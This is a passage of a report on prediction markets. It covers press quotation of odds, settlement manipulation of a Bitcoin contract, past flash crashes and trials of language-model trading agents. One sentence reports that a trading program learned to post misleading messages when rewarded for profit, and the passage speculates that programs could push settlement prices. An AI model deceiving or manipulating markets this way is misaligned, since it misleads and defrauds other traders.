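To find quotations, they collected 6,990 English-language articles that mention prediction-market platforms and picked out 1,826 sentences containing something like a market probability. A search program compared each sentence with the titles of 23,563 markets, giving more weight to rare words and taking account of names, dates and the direction of the odds. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then judged whether the sentence really quoted market odds and whether the program had found the right market. Of the 1,582 quotations judged genuine, they could link 918 to a specific market. Two people checked a sample of 303 without seeing the model's answers. The first checker judged 98.7% of the quotations genuine and 97.6% of the links correct. The check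 gives much less information about how many quotations the method missed.

In the three days after a dislocation, articles quoted a market's odds about 33% more often than in the same market's ordinary weeks. Ibrahim and Zaki do not claim that the price moves caused the coverage, since a debate or a court ruling can produce both. Nearly three quarters of the first quotations came after the move, but some of the rest may have come before it.

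News articles quoted only about 1.4% of dislocations within seven days. A market's existing prominence predicted quotation nearly four times as strongly as the size of the move did. In the least active fifth of markets, the typical five-point move came with $5,171 of net buying or selling and had a 0.55% chance of being quoted, compared with $56,927 and 6.9% in the most active fifth.

Ibrahim and Zaki divide the first number by the second to estimate the cost of a price move that ends up in the news. The estimate is between $0.7 million and $1 million at every level of activity, so they found no group of markets that are both cheap to move and often quoted. This estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. Traders keep the contracts they buy and can sell them again, so they lose much less money than they trade. But real news lay behind many of these moves, and journalists may be less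 likely to quote a move with no news behind it. The cost estimates also leave out contracts with more than 50,000 trades, which would include the most famous ones.

We still don't know how often the press repeats a price that later reverses. Ibrahim and Zaki did not track prices after they were quoted, but they point out that an article stays online after the odds have moved back, and that nothing obliges the newspaper to correct it. Someone could find out from their data by comparing each quoted price with the price a day and a week later. Later news can reverse a sound forecast, so a price that moved back was not necessarily wrong. The comparison would therefore need a control group of similar price moves that nobody quoted.

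Heavily traded contracts are usually priced close to the eventual outcome. Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026), in *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, studied 679 of the largest Polymarket contracts. Contracts priced within 25 points of the outcome a week before settlement accounted for 68.2% of the money traded, and their average error was about 3 points. Another 22.1% was in 19 popular contracts with large errors, mostly about the 2024 presidential election.

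This is somewhat reassuring about the prices journalists quote most, but the measure is crude. It counts a price of 67% on the winning candidate as an error of 33 points, even if 67% was the right estimate at the time. It would also miss most pushes of the size used on Manifold, because a contract pushed from 3% to 8% still counts as accurate if the event doesn't happen.

### How a public price could change the event

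In the cases so far, traders could not affect the event they were betting on. Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that a well-known price can also change what happens, because people know that everyone else can see it. A donor who privately doubts a candidate may keep giving as long as other donors seem confident. Once a public price falls, the donor knows that others have doubts and that they have seen the same price. Donors, journalists and party officials can then change course at once. The price can serve as this common reference point even if it is inaccurate.

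Election odds can make the predicted result more likely or less likely. Donors who abandon a candidate because of poor odds make that candidate more likely to lose. Supporters of a clear favourite may stay at home, which makes a win less likely than the odds imply.

Nechepurenko expects a price move to influence people only if it lasts, if traders broadly agree on it and if many of them are behind it. A proposed index multiplies three numbers:

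index = VR × (1 − TS) × (1 − H).

VR is the variance of 30-minute price changes divided by six times the variance of 5-minute changes. It is above 1 when moves tend to continue and below 1 when they tend to reverse. TS is 1 when buying and selling are equal and 0 when all trading goes one way. H approaches 1 when a single trader holds most of the money at stake. Nechepurenko applies the index to three shocks in Polymarket's contract on a Trump victory in 2024.

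| Event | First change in Trump's price | Change after four hours | Estimated index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Trump debate, 27 June | +11.1 points | +2.0 points | 0.15 |
| Assassination attempt, 13 July | +10.9 points | +10.9 points | 0.68 |
| Biden's withdrawal, 21 July | −3.9 points | −2.0 points | 0.22 |

The first two jumps were almost the same size. A journalist who quoted the debate price at its peak would have reported a figure 9 points above the price four hours later, but the price after the assassination attempt would still have been current.

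The index values are much less reliable than the prices. Nechepurenko inferred parts of them from verbal descriptions of the trading and, for lack of data, assumed that positions were equally concentrated in all three events. Nechepurenko also did not measure what donors or officials did after each jump, so the prediction that the second jump influenced them more is untested.

The debate also moved another contract, on whether Biden would leave the race. Its price rose from about 19% before the debate to about 50% the next day, and Biden withdrew three weeks later. Nechepurenko treats this as a weak signal because the debate jump reversed, but that reversal was in the Trump contract. The withdrawal contract might be a better candidate for feedback through events, since a few hundred donors and officials could put real pressure on Biden. But they had also seen the debate and the polls, and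 nobody has separated the effect of the odds from that of everything else.

Nechepurenko adds that people may trust a market most when its price is easiest to move. Polymarket's election contract was most influential in the summer of 2024, when a trade of a given size moved the price more than ten times as far as it did near election day. Ibrahim and Zaki's results seem to conflict with this, because the markets that journalists quote most often are also the most expensive to move. But both can be right, because Ibrahim and Zaki compared different markets, while Nechepurenko compares one market at different times.

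### Did the odds change any votes?

There is little evidence that they did. Nechepurenko cites David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra, who found that public forecasts have mixed effects on behaviour and that people often overstate those effects. Nechepurenko therefore expects most of the influence to pass through donors, officials and the media, and direct effects on voters to be the exception.

The lasting jump in Trump's Polymarket odds in July 2024 gives a rough check on whether market odds influence voters. *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (2025) compares Polymarket's odds with poll-based forecasts during the campaign. After the assassination attempt, Trump's odds rose on Polymarket, but the poll-based forecasts did not change. If many voters had moved towards Trump because the odds made him look likely to win, the polls should have shown it. The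 polls could have missed a small shift, and they would not have measured any change in donations.

Two famous forecasting misses from 2016 are sometimes cited as self-defeating forecasts, though Nechepurenko concedes that the record can't distinguish that effect from ordinary error. Betting markets gave Remain about a 75% chance on the day of the Brexit referendum, and forecasts gave Hillary Clinton 84% to 90% in October. Complacent supporters may have stayed at home in both cases, but neither result needs a special explanation, since events with a 25% chance happen a quarter of the time.

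The links are easier to see in finance. In April 2024, after a high inflation figure, the market-implied chance of a US interest-rate cut in June fell from about 50% to 19.4% in a day, and traders and firms adjusted their positions in response. The new odds affected the prices of other assets, which the Federal Reserve watches along with much else, but even here they did not decide what it would do.

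### When a contract pays traders to move the outcome

The clearest field evidence that a contract can affect its own outcome comes from a Polymarket contract launched in February 2026, which pays one dollar if Bitcoin's price rises over a five-minute window. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) shows that traders bought this contract and then traded Bitcoin in the last few seconds of the window to make the contract pay.

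Suppose a trader holds 20,000 contracts and Bitcoin is almost exactly at its starting price. If the trader buys enough Bitcoin to raise the chance of it finishing higher from 50% to 60%, the contracts are worth $2,000 more on average. The trader profits on average if buying and reselling the Bitcoin costs less than that.

On Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, net buying or selling in the final ten seconds of each window rose by about 50% after the launch. The rise was about 3.9 times as large in the 6% of windows where the contract's odds were nearly even as in the rest. Within the next ten seconds, Bitcoin's price reversed about a quarter of its move in the near-even windows and a tenth in the others, which would not be expected if the price had responded to real information.

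Dai and colleagues next selected the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading. A side that the market gave a 90% to 100% chance of winning just before the close lost 1% of the time in ordinary windows, but 34% of the time in the selected windows when the late trading went against it. The selection explains part of this difference, since heavy selling lowers the price whatever the seller's motive. The reversals are better evidence that many of these trades carried no information.

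Dai and colleagues also identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. These accounts made $8.2 million in the selected windows and broke even in the others, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the selected windows. The researchers chose these accounts for their profits in those windows, so the size of the profits proves little by itself, and a few of the accounts may have been lucky.

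A rule change in August 2026 gave a stronger test. Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, soon taken over the final 60 seconds, instead of the price at a single moment. A push in the last ten seconds then moved the settlement price only a sixth as far. The unusual trading largely disappeared, and the pushes that remained no longer changed who won. Accounts that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in the 79 days after. Profits would also have fallen if those accounts had just been lucky, but luck can't explain why the late trading in Bitcoin stopped at the same time. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which was always harder to push, had shown only a 7% rise in late trading and no reversal.

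Here the holder of the contract moves the outcome directly, whereas a bank run set off by the odds requires depositors to believe them. The odds still matter, because a manipulator can use near-even odds to find where a small push is most likely to decide the result. Few contracts are so easy to influence. A trader can move the price of Bitcoin by a hundredth of a percent for a few seconds, but has no comparable way to change the inflation rate.

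### If agents are the readers

None of these researchers identified language-model agents among the traders or readers they studied, so what the results imply for agents is inference.

Agents could correct prices in neglected markets, because a program can check thousands of prices that no person looks at. But they need an incentive, and a five-cent reward may not cover the searches and model calls needed for an independent estimate. Looking up the existing price costs almost nothing, so agents might often read prices in small markets but seldom correct them.

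Obscurity would also protect a market less. Ibrahim and Zaki's result depends on journalists ignoring little-known markets, but an agent researching a narrow question may look for one. In the least active fifth of markets, they estimate a cost of about $933,000 for each five-point move that reaches the news, because so few moves are quoted. If half of the agents working on a question looked up its price, the same calculation would give about $10,000 for each move that an agent reads. The one-half is an assumption, since nobody has measured the share. An agent could also find an old article and treat its odds as current after the market has moved back.

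Nechepurenko expects AI systems to react to public odds faster and in the same way as each other, but describes the stronger versions of this claim as speculative. The weak evidence that odds affect voters is little reassurance about agents, because voters have to change their minds and then go to the polls, while an agent can act on the odds directly. For example, an agent that manages a company's cash may be instructed to move deposits whenever the odds of a bank failure pass 20%, and it would do so every time. The shared errors measured in groups of models make simultaneous action more likely, but no field study has yet recorded an event that agents caused in this way.

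Copies of one model would also score well on Nechepurenko's index. If a hundred accounts run by the same model all buy and hold, the price move lasts, the trading goes one way, and no account has a large share of the money. The index would rate this as a broad consensus, although the trades might reflect little more than one opinion.

In the Bitcoin contract, the precise timing of many late trades suggests that programs placed them, though Dai and colleagues do not say what software the accounts used. Byrd's trading program learned to post misleading messages when its only reward was profit. A program with the same reward and access to both Polymarket and a Bitcoin exchange might learn to push the settlement price, but nobody has tested this.

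Researchers could use the Manifold design to test how manipulated prices affect agents' beliefs. They would push prices up or down at random, at a cost of about a dollar per market, then ask forecasting agents about the same questions and let them search as usual. If prices in the two groups differed by 10 points and the agents' forecasts differed by 4, the agents would be passing on 40% of the error the experimenters had created.

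## Flash events: what earlier trading algorithms show

Programs traded shares and futures long before language models existed, and their record shows what can happen when machines react to data that machines produced. The most striking cases are flash events, in which a price moves a long way and usually returns within minutes, without news about value that would justify the move. Some of the programs involved acted on a single number or a few keywords, so their mistakes are easier to trace than a language model's.

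### 6 May 2010: selling in step with volume

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indexes fell by 5% to 6% in less than five minutes, then recovered most of the loss within about twenty minutes. The official account is a joint report by staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length, and an early version of their study was one of the report's sources.

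The report begins with the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. Each contract was then worth about $50,000. Worries about European debt had already unsettled the market (CNNMoney, 2010). At 2:32 p.m. a fund company, Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. Its target each minute was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly this completed the order.

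| Time (Eastern) | What happened, according to the joint report |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts. High-frequency traders (firms whose programs buy and resell within seconds) and other buyers absorb its sales. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts they have accumulated. The E-mini falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, and add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%. |
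| 2:45:28 | Standing orders to buy have shrunk to under 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and soon rises. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to where it was before the drop. |

Individual shares continued to trade erratically after futures prices had begun to recover. The consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Many customers had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls far enough, and these orders reached the market when there were hardly any buyers.

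The 9% rule was presumably meant to keep the sales from overwhelming the market. When trading is heavy, a seller can usually find buyers, so volume is normally a fair sign of liquidity, the amount people can trade without moving the price much. But a contract that changes hands ten times in a minute adds ten to the volume, even if nobody wants to keep it. The program's own sales added to this repeated trading, which raised the volume and so made the program sell faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post from the day the report came out, treated this loop as central to the crash.

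A small model shows how strong the loop could be. Let b be the number of contracts that would change hands each minute without the program, and suppose each contract it sells creates g contracts of volume, counting the sale itself and the resales that follow. If V is the volume in one minute, then

next V = b + 0.09 × g × V.

As long as g is below 1/0.09, or about 11, volume settles at b / (1 − 0.09g). If g is higher, volume and selling grow every minute until the program has nothing left to sell. On the three days before the crash, by Kirilenko and colleagues' count, about 99 E-minis changed hands per second, or 5,920 a minute. Using that figure for b gives:

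| Times each contract changes hands (g) | Volume per minute | Program's sales per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,500 | 590 |
| 5 | 10,800 | 970 |
| 10 | 59,200 | 5,330 |

The program sold about 35,000 contracts between its start and the pause, or about 2,600 a minute. That is nearly five times what the rule would have produced at the earlier days' average volume. The loop doesn't explain all of the difference, because volume rises anyway when traders are nervous. Traders also passed contracts among themselves fastest in the last 14 seconds before the pause, too late to have much effect on a program that set its pace by the whole previous minute's volume.

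The joint report compares the 6 May sale with another large sale by the same company within the previous twelve months. The earlier sale used people as well as programs that took account of price and time, and its first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the whole order took about 20 minutes. But the report also shows that after the pause the program sold its last 40,000 contracts much faster than it had been selling before, while the price was rising. The crash therefore came from rapid selling combined with a shortage of buyers, which the program had no way of detecting.

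### What caused the crash?

Euromoney's *Circular trading* reported soon afterwards that the regulators had not convinced everyone in the business. Many people blamed the high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues checked this using a record of every E-mini trade, with codes for the accounts on each side. They grouped the accounts by how they had traded on the previous three days, then tested whether the link between each group's holdings and the price changed during the fall. It changed for slower market makers, who also buy and resell within the day, but not for the high-frequency traders.

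The high-frequency traders therefore seem to have stayed in the market without panicking, but their positions were too small to absorb the selling. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. During the fall, long-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. Traders who could sell shares against the contracts bought most of this excess, which spread the fall to the stock market.

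That result shows that the high-frequency traders did not behave unusually, but they could still have contributed to the crash. Buying and reselling within seconds is harmless when other buyers are waiting, but during the crash, without those buyers, it inflated trading volume. Kirilenko and colleagues also make no claim about cause, because prices and traders' holdings affect each other.

Five years later, suspicion also fell on Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the CFTC (2015) charged with spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that others misjudge supply or demand. According to a court order reported by Hedgeweek, Sarao's fake sell orders on 6 May 2010 totalled $170 million to $200 million, or 20% to 29% of all sell orders on the book. Sarao admitted to the CFTC (2016) that he had manipulated the E-mini by spoofing on at least 12 days, including 6 May.

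Sarao's orders may not have caused the crash, since he had cancelled the main ones by 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a separate paper with the same main title, examined every order at millisecond intervals. They found that orders far from the current price, where Sarao's were, had almost no bearing on later prices. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash and find the joint report's explanation consistent with their data. They concede, though, that nobody can rule out that a program was watching those distant orders and stopped buying because of them.

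Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that the five-second pause ended the fall. Reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, had been arriving later and later since the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label them as late, and the recovery started almost at once. Traders may have withdrawn because they could no longer trust the data, and returned when they could tell which prices were old. The researchers call this idea preliminary.

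The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen point to a breakdown in arbitrage between markets. Normally, if the E-mini is cheaper than SPY, arbitrageurs buy the first and sell the second until the prices agree. INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* explains that this trade had largely stopped shortly before the crash, so the seller had to rely on buyers in the E-mini market alone. At one point, sellers were offering E-minis for more than 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

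These explanations are mostly compatible. A seller that ignores price does damage only when buyers are absent, and stale data or a broken arbitrage link could each explain their absence. There is good evidence that the program worked through the volume loop, but weaker evidence of how much of the fall the loop caused.

### 23 April 2013: one false report

On 23 April 2013 a hacker took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell 0.9%, which erased $136 billion of share value according to The Week's *How Twitter fueled a market swoon*. The agency said the post was false, and prices recovered within minutes.

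Nobody has established who sold first. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, reports the view of Eric Hunsader, who ran a market-data firm. Hunsader saw no reaction from high-frequency traders until 15 seconds after the post, though their programs normally respond within milliseconds. He concluded that people made the first trades and programs joined in once prices fell. The delay is weak evidence that people sold first, since a cheap program might be slow. Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, blames a program, probably from a small firm, that searched for words such as "explosion" and "White House". Rogow says its sales set off programs that follow price trends, but also that regulators hadn't identified the firm.

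In the second stage of both accounts, programs sold because the price was falling. This is feedback through beliefs, or at least its mechanical equivalent. The first stage is false input that the programs shared, as in the simulated market where every agent read the same false commentary.

The first sellers may have acted reasonably. If a real attack would have lowered share prices by 5%, a fall of 0.9% means the market put the chance that the report was true at about 18%. That isn't obviously too high for a post from a major news agency's own account. The trend followers more clearly made a mistake, because they treated the sales as further bad news when the sellers knew only what the post had told them.

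Rogow describes trading firms whose software also checked where the posts came from and whether other verified sources had the story. Nothing confirmed the report, so the software blocked its own trades.

### 7 April 2025: the rally as confirmation

By 7 April 2025, share prices had been falling for days because of President Trump's new tariffs. At about 8:30 that morning, a Fox News presenter asked Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, whether there might be a 90-day pause, and Hassett gave a noncommittal reply. Less than two hours later, a headline falsely reported that Hassett had said Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. It set off a rally worth trillions of dollars.

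In *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause*, Czopek (2025) reconstructs how a headline about a tariff pause spread. Prices started to rise at 10:09. The first post Czopek found, from an X account with about 700 followers, appeared at 10:11. At 10:13 the headline was repeated by Walter Bloomberg, an account with 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News. Presenters on the business channel CNBC, trying to explain the rally, read the claim out and then put it on screen. Reuters published a story that credited CNBC. The White House's denial reached viewers at 10:33.

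The people behind the Walter Bloomberg account later told the Wall Street Journal that they had seen the headline in another account's post and judged it credible "given the market movement". But the market had moved because traders had seen the headline, so treating the movement as separate evidence was double counting.

Suppose a reader gives a headline a 30% chance of being true, and thinks a sudden rally is five times as likely if the headline is true than if it is false. Seeing the rally then raises the reader's estimate to 68%. But if traders would buy on seeing the headline whether or not it was true, the rally is equally likely in both cases, and the estimate should have stayed at 30%.

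A Reuters headline then made the rally appear to be the effect of comments that Hassett had never made. It read "Wall Street reverses course after Hassett's comments on tariff pause" (Euronews, 2025). When NBC News asked the person behind the earliest known post for a source, the person named CNBC and Reuters and pointed to a Reuters headline published nine minutes after the post. The person later said that trading desks had been circulating the headline in the post since 10:09. Its origin is still unknown.

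Automation's role is also unclear, because these timelines don't identify who was buying at 10:09. The documented errors came from people, who ran the accounts, chose the captions and wrote the stories. Still, each of them made the same mistake as a trading agent that treats a price and a few search results as separate pieces of evidence.

Two days later Trump announced a 90-day pause for every country except China. The price of a hypothetical contract on whether such a pause would happen by the end of the month would have jumped at 10:15 on 7 April for a bad reason, yet anyone who later compared prices with outcomes would have scored that jump well. Outcomes are therefore a poor guide to single flash events, and a fair judgement must be based on what the evidence supported at the time.

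### Knight Capital: a fault inside the program

Automated trading can also go wrong without any misreading of the market. The 2010 program did what its users had told it to do, but on 1 August 2012 a faulty software update cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's later order, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of the firm's eight servers, which reactivated an old function there. The function no longer registered when customers' orders had been filled, so it kept sending more. It turned 212 small orders into more than four million trades.

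### What algorithms do on ordinary days

Famous failures are a biased sample. Most research on automated trading covers ordinary days, and its findings are favourable on the whole. In *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (2014), Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan found that high-frequency traders tended to buy before lasting price rises and to trade against temporary errors, so on balance they moved prices towards value. In *Rise of the Machines* (2014), Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues found signs that programs' strategies in currency markets were highly correlated. They also found that prices became more efficient and that the correlation did no harm to the market on average. This is consistent with Ross and colleagues' finding that agreement among traders helps when it is about value.

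Programs that read the news have a similar record. Their effect is hard to measure because an article moves the price whether a person or a program reads it. Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2018), in *First to "Read" the News*, studied a company that sells instant computer-generated ratings of news articles, and used later revisions of its product to find articles that the original ratings had misjudged. If a price follows a wrong rating, it must be responding to the rating rather than to the article. The ratings made prices respond faster to news but reduced liquidity. Wrong ratings distorted prices only slightly, and other traders soon corrected the distortion.

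When a trading algorithm misreads information, the resulting price error is usually small and brief. Large errors seem to require something more, such as a false belief that most traders share or a shortage of buyers.

Fast programs may also do less visible harm by discouraging research. Brian Weller, in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (2018), measured how much of the news in US companies' earnings announcements was in the share price beforehand. If traders have done their research, the price should move before the announcement and jump less when it comes. Across 54,879 company-quarters, an increase of one standard deviation in algorithmic trading was associated with 9% to 13% less information in the price beforehand.

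The probable reason is the one Grossman and Stiglitz gave for why perfectly informative prices can't last. Each small lot a researcher buys reveals some of what they know, and a fast program can use that to buy ahead of their remaining lots. The agent in the worked LMSR trade expected to earn $5.66 by raising the price from 0.50 to 0.667. If it splits the purchase into ten equal lots, and a program recognises the first as informed and buys the other nine itself, the agent's expected profit falls to $1.10 and the program gets the other $4.56. If the research cost $2, the agent loses money on it and will not do it next time.

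The program makes the price reach 0.667 sooner, until one day the price doesn't move because nobody has looked for the report. In Kirilenko and colleagues' data, high-frequency traders were good at buying just before the price rose. They usually made about 34% of the purchases that accepted a seller's standing offer, but their share was 58% in the last 100 contracts before a price rise and 15% in the first 100 after it.

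### How language-model agents differ

Language-model agents are far slower than these programs. The Kalshi agents of Zhang and colleagues ran every 15 to 45 minutes, so the E-mini's entire fall and recovery could have happened between two runs. These gaps protect agents from the shortest events, but agents can still wake in the middle of longer ones. In 2025, an agent that woke at 10:25 would have found a sharp rally, a CNBC caption and a Reuters story, eight minutes before the denial. Slowness is also a design choice. The simulated agents of Wang and Saxena responded to headlines as they arrived, and all of them sold within four minutes.

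Agents read much more than a volume figure, which should help. In 2010, an agent with access to the order book could have seen that buyers were vanishing while volume soared. But extra inputs protect an agent only if they have separate origins. A trader who required a second source would have stayed out in 2013, because there was none, but the 2025 headline would have passed the same check within minutes. Michigan Public (2025) reports that dozens of verified accounts reshared it, and Reuters and CNBC are the sort of outlets a careful agent would look for.

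It would have been better to check where each report got its information, which a language model can do but a keyword program can't. At 10:14 that morning, one minute after the largest account had posted, the website ForexLive warned that the headline was everywhere and its source was unclear. A language model could have given that warning more weight than fifty copies of the claim. Whether it would have done so probably depends on the model, since the 2013 hoax fooled two of the three that Wang and Saxena tested.

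That difference between models matters more when many traders use the same model. The programs of 2013 came from different firms, and some stayed out of the market because their designers had made different choices. If most agents ran on one model, they would tend to pass or fail the check together. An agent also has a reason to skip the check, because by the time a trader has verified a true report, the price will already have moved.

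### Why a thin market may not bounce back

Shares recovered within minutes in all three events, largely because buying during the drop was so profitable. In 2010 the E-mini lost about 5% before the pause and had regained it by 2:55. A trader who bought one contract near the bottom made roughly $2,500 in ten minutes, and could have bought hundreds. Professional traders watch that market all day. On Manifold, by contrast, reversing a five-point price push earned about five cents, and three quarters of the average push remained a week later.

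Traders can also compare the prices of SPY and the E-mini with each other and with the prices of the 500 shares that both track. The 2010 flash crash was worst when that comparison failed. Many prediction-market contracts have no equivalent on another platform. Those that do may differ in their rules, so a gap between the two prices isn't always an error.

The false reports of 2013 and 2025 were also unusually easy to deny, because the White House could answer both and had good reason to do so quickly. A rumour of secret merger talks or an unannounced court ruling may go unanswered for weeks, because the people who know the truth are often forbidden to comment.

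In Aldrich and colleagues' simulation, the chance of a flash crash also depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up standing orders to slower traders who trade on value. In a small prediction market, the slower group may be only two or three people, who may be offline when a crash begins.

Even a quick recovery can come too late if a contract settles first. A contract on whether the S&P 500 would be above a certain level at 10:15 on 7 April 2025 could have paid the wrong side because of the false headline, before the White House denied it.

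## What is known about AI agents trading in live markets

Investigators could reconstruct the 2010 flash crash because they had a record of every trade and knew the selling program's rule. Nobody has published anything comparable for language-model agents. The evidence so far consists of companies' announcements, a few contests with small sums, and trading records that don't show which accounts belong to programs.

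### How agents gained access

On 27 May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect an AI agent of their choice to a separate account that holds only the money they put into it (Robinhood, 2026). At first the service covered only shares, but Robinhood promised to add event contracts (prediction-market contracts) later.

Robinhood (2026) reported that by 29 September more than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts, and agents were using the broker's tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account a day, but most of them may not be trades. The tools also supply market data and details of the customer's portfolio, so an agent could use them all day just to watch prices.

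The September announcement also introduced agents inside Robinhood's own app, for customers who wouldn't know how to connect one. Customers can choose between models from several developers, but OpenAI's GPT-Luna is free to use until the end of 2026. If most customers choose it, their agents will make the same mistakes. Customers can also subscribe to outside data, including which shares people are discussing on social media and how other investors are positioned. Agents that use this data will partly be reading the effects of each other's trades.

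On 23 September, the app Public announced a service that connects AI agents to prediction markets (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). An agent can trade Kalshi contracts directly or use Kalshi's odds as a signal for trades in other assets. The customer describes a strategy, and the AI turns it into fixed rules. After the customer approves the rules, they run as ordinary code.

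The language model therefore does not assess the market at the moment of the trade. Suppose many customers have approved a rule that sells property shares when the odds of an interest-rate rise pass 60%. A purchase that lifts the odds from 59% to 61% would trigger all of these sales at once, whether it reflected real news or one trader's carelessness. If other traders took the fall in property shares as a sign that rates would rise, they might buy the contract and push the odds up again. Such a rule works much like the selling program of 2010, and it can't double-count evidence as a reasoning agent can, because it doesn't form or revise beliefs.

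### The markets they are joining

Kalshi and Polymarket together handled $53 billion of trades in July 2026, up from $26 billion in May 2026 and $1.9 billion in May 2025. *Sports trading drives boom in prediction markets’ trading volume* (Radde, 2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center, reports these figures and attributes most of the doubling since May 2026 to sports.

Such totals are a poor guide to a typical contract. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the top 1% of events on Polymarket accounted for 64% of the trading.

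Some of the busiest contracts are too fast for the agents researchers have studied. Dai and colleagues report that by March 2026, Polymarket's contracts on short-term cryptocurrency price moves were trading about $30 million to $40 million a day, and the five-minute contract was the most heavily traded. An agent that runs every 15 minutes could trade in at most one of every three five-minute windows.

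### Six agents with $10,000 each

Prediction Arena is the most detailed public test of agents in a live prediction market. Zhang and colleagues ran six models on Kalshi with real money for 57 days, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. No human overrode individual trades, and all six models lost money.

| Model | Trades | Share of settled positions that won | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | 31% | −16.0% |
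| Grok 4.20 (checkpoint) | 424 | 52% | −20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | 48% | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | 41% | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | 29% | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | 15% | −30.8% |

The average loss was 24%. Newer models have since replaced all six. Zhang and colleagues also tried four newer models, but only with simulated money and for three days, which is too short to judge their skill.

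Trading costs could explain a good part of the losses. Zhang and colleagues note that the gap between bid and offer was often 2 to 5 cents. An agent that buys at 50 cents and sells at 48 also pays about 1.75 cents in fees on each trade, so it loses 5.5 cents, or 11% of its stake, although the market hasn't moved. The agents closed between 51% and 83% of their positions before settlement, so they often paid trading costs on both the purchase and the sale.

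The same six models lost an average of only 1.1% on Polymarket from 9 February. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with a 22.6% loss on Kalshi over the same month. The Kalshi figure is hard to reconcile with their table, which implies that the accounts there lost about 12% between 14 February and 9 March. The agents also traded less on Polymarket, where one made no trades and the others made between 18 and 155 each.

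It is unclear how much the agents followed prices. They were instructed to trade only when they expected to gain after fees, so an agent that simply accepted the market's probability would have had no reason to trade. These agents made 2,916 trades, so they evidently did more than copy the odds. But the prompt also gave them a second way to make money, by betting on price movements and selling before settlement. An agent that buys because the price has been rising is following the price, even if its own estimate of the event's probability is different. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many trades were of this kind.

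How often the agents held the same positions is also not reported. Overlap was likely, because every agent chose from the same 29 series of markets, and between 71% and 97% of each agent's settled positions were in weather markets. But the agents' positions clearly differed. Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.1 Fast, two models from the same developer, won 52% and 15% of their settled positions, which would be impossible if they had held the same ones. On 11 February, Grok 4.20 lost 9% of its account within about five hours when it lost several related bets, while the worst loss for Claude Opus 4.5 that day was 2.6%.

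### Other live contests

A November 2026 survey of trading agents by Ren and colleagues describes several similar contests outside prediction markets. In Alpha Arena, six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money, and most lost money over a short season. The models' stated confidence did not predict their results. In DeepFund, one of nine models made a profit over 24 trading days, while the S&P 500 fell 6.9%.

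Two findings in the survey bear on whether agents will trade alike. LiveTradeBench found that models had distinct and stable trading styles. GPT-4.1 had the best return on shares but lost more than 30% on prediction markets because it overreacted. In Agent Market Arena, the agent's design affected profit more than the underlying model did. If this is generally true, agents built by different firms on one model may trade less alike than copies of that model in a laboratory. Profits are an indirect guide to how alike agents trade, though, because two agents can make the same mistaken bet and earn different returns if one bets ten times as much.

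### Three kinds of program

News reports often speak of "bots", which can mean very different kinds of programs. An arbitrage program looks for inconsistent prices. If Yes on an event costs 40 cents on Kalshi and No costs 55 cents on Polymarket, and both contracts settle by the same rules, buying one of each costs 95 cents and always pays a dollar. A market-making program might offer to buy at 48 cents and sell at 50, and tries to earn the difference many times a day. Neither program needs to forecast the event, whereas a language-model agent like those in Prediction Arena makes a forecast and bets on it.

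These programs affect a pricing error differently. An arbitrage program spreads part of the error to the other platform by buying the contract where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. An agent that checks both platforms will then find matching prices and may treat them as confirmation. A market maker moves its quotes after a large purchase in case the buyer had better information. Only an opinion-forming agent can double-count the price or consult other evidence to correct the error.

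These categories overlap. Public's agents use a language model to write the rule and ordinary code to trade on it, and a customer could also ask a language model to write an arbitrage program.

### What trading records reveal about bots

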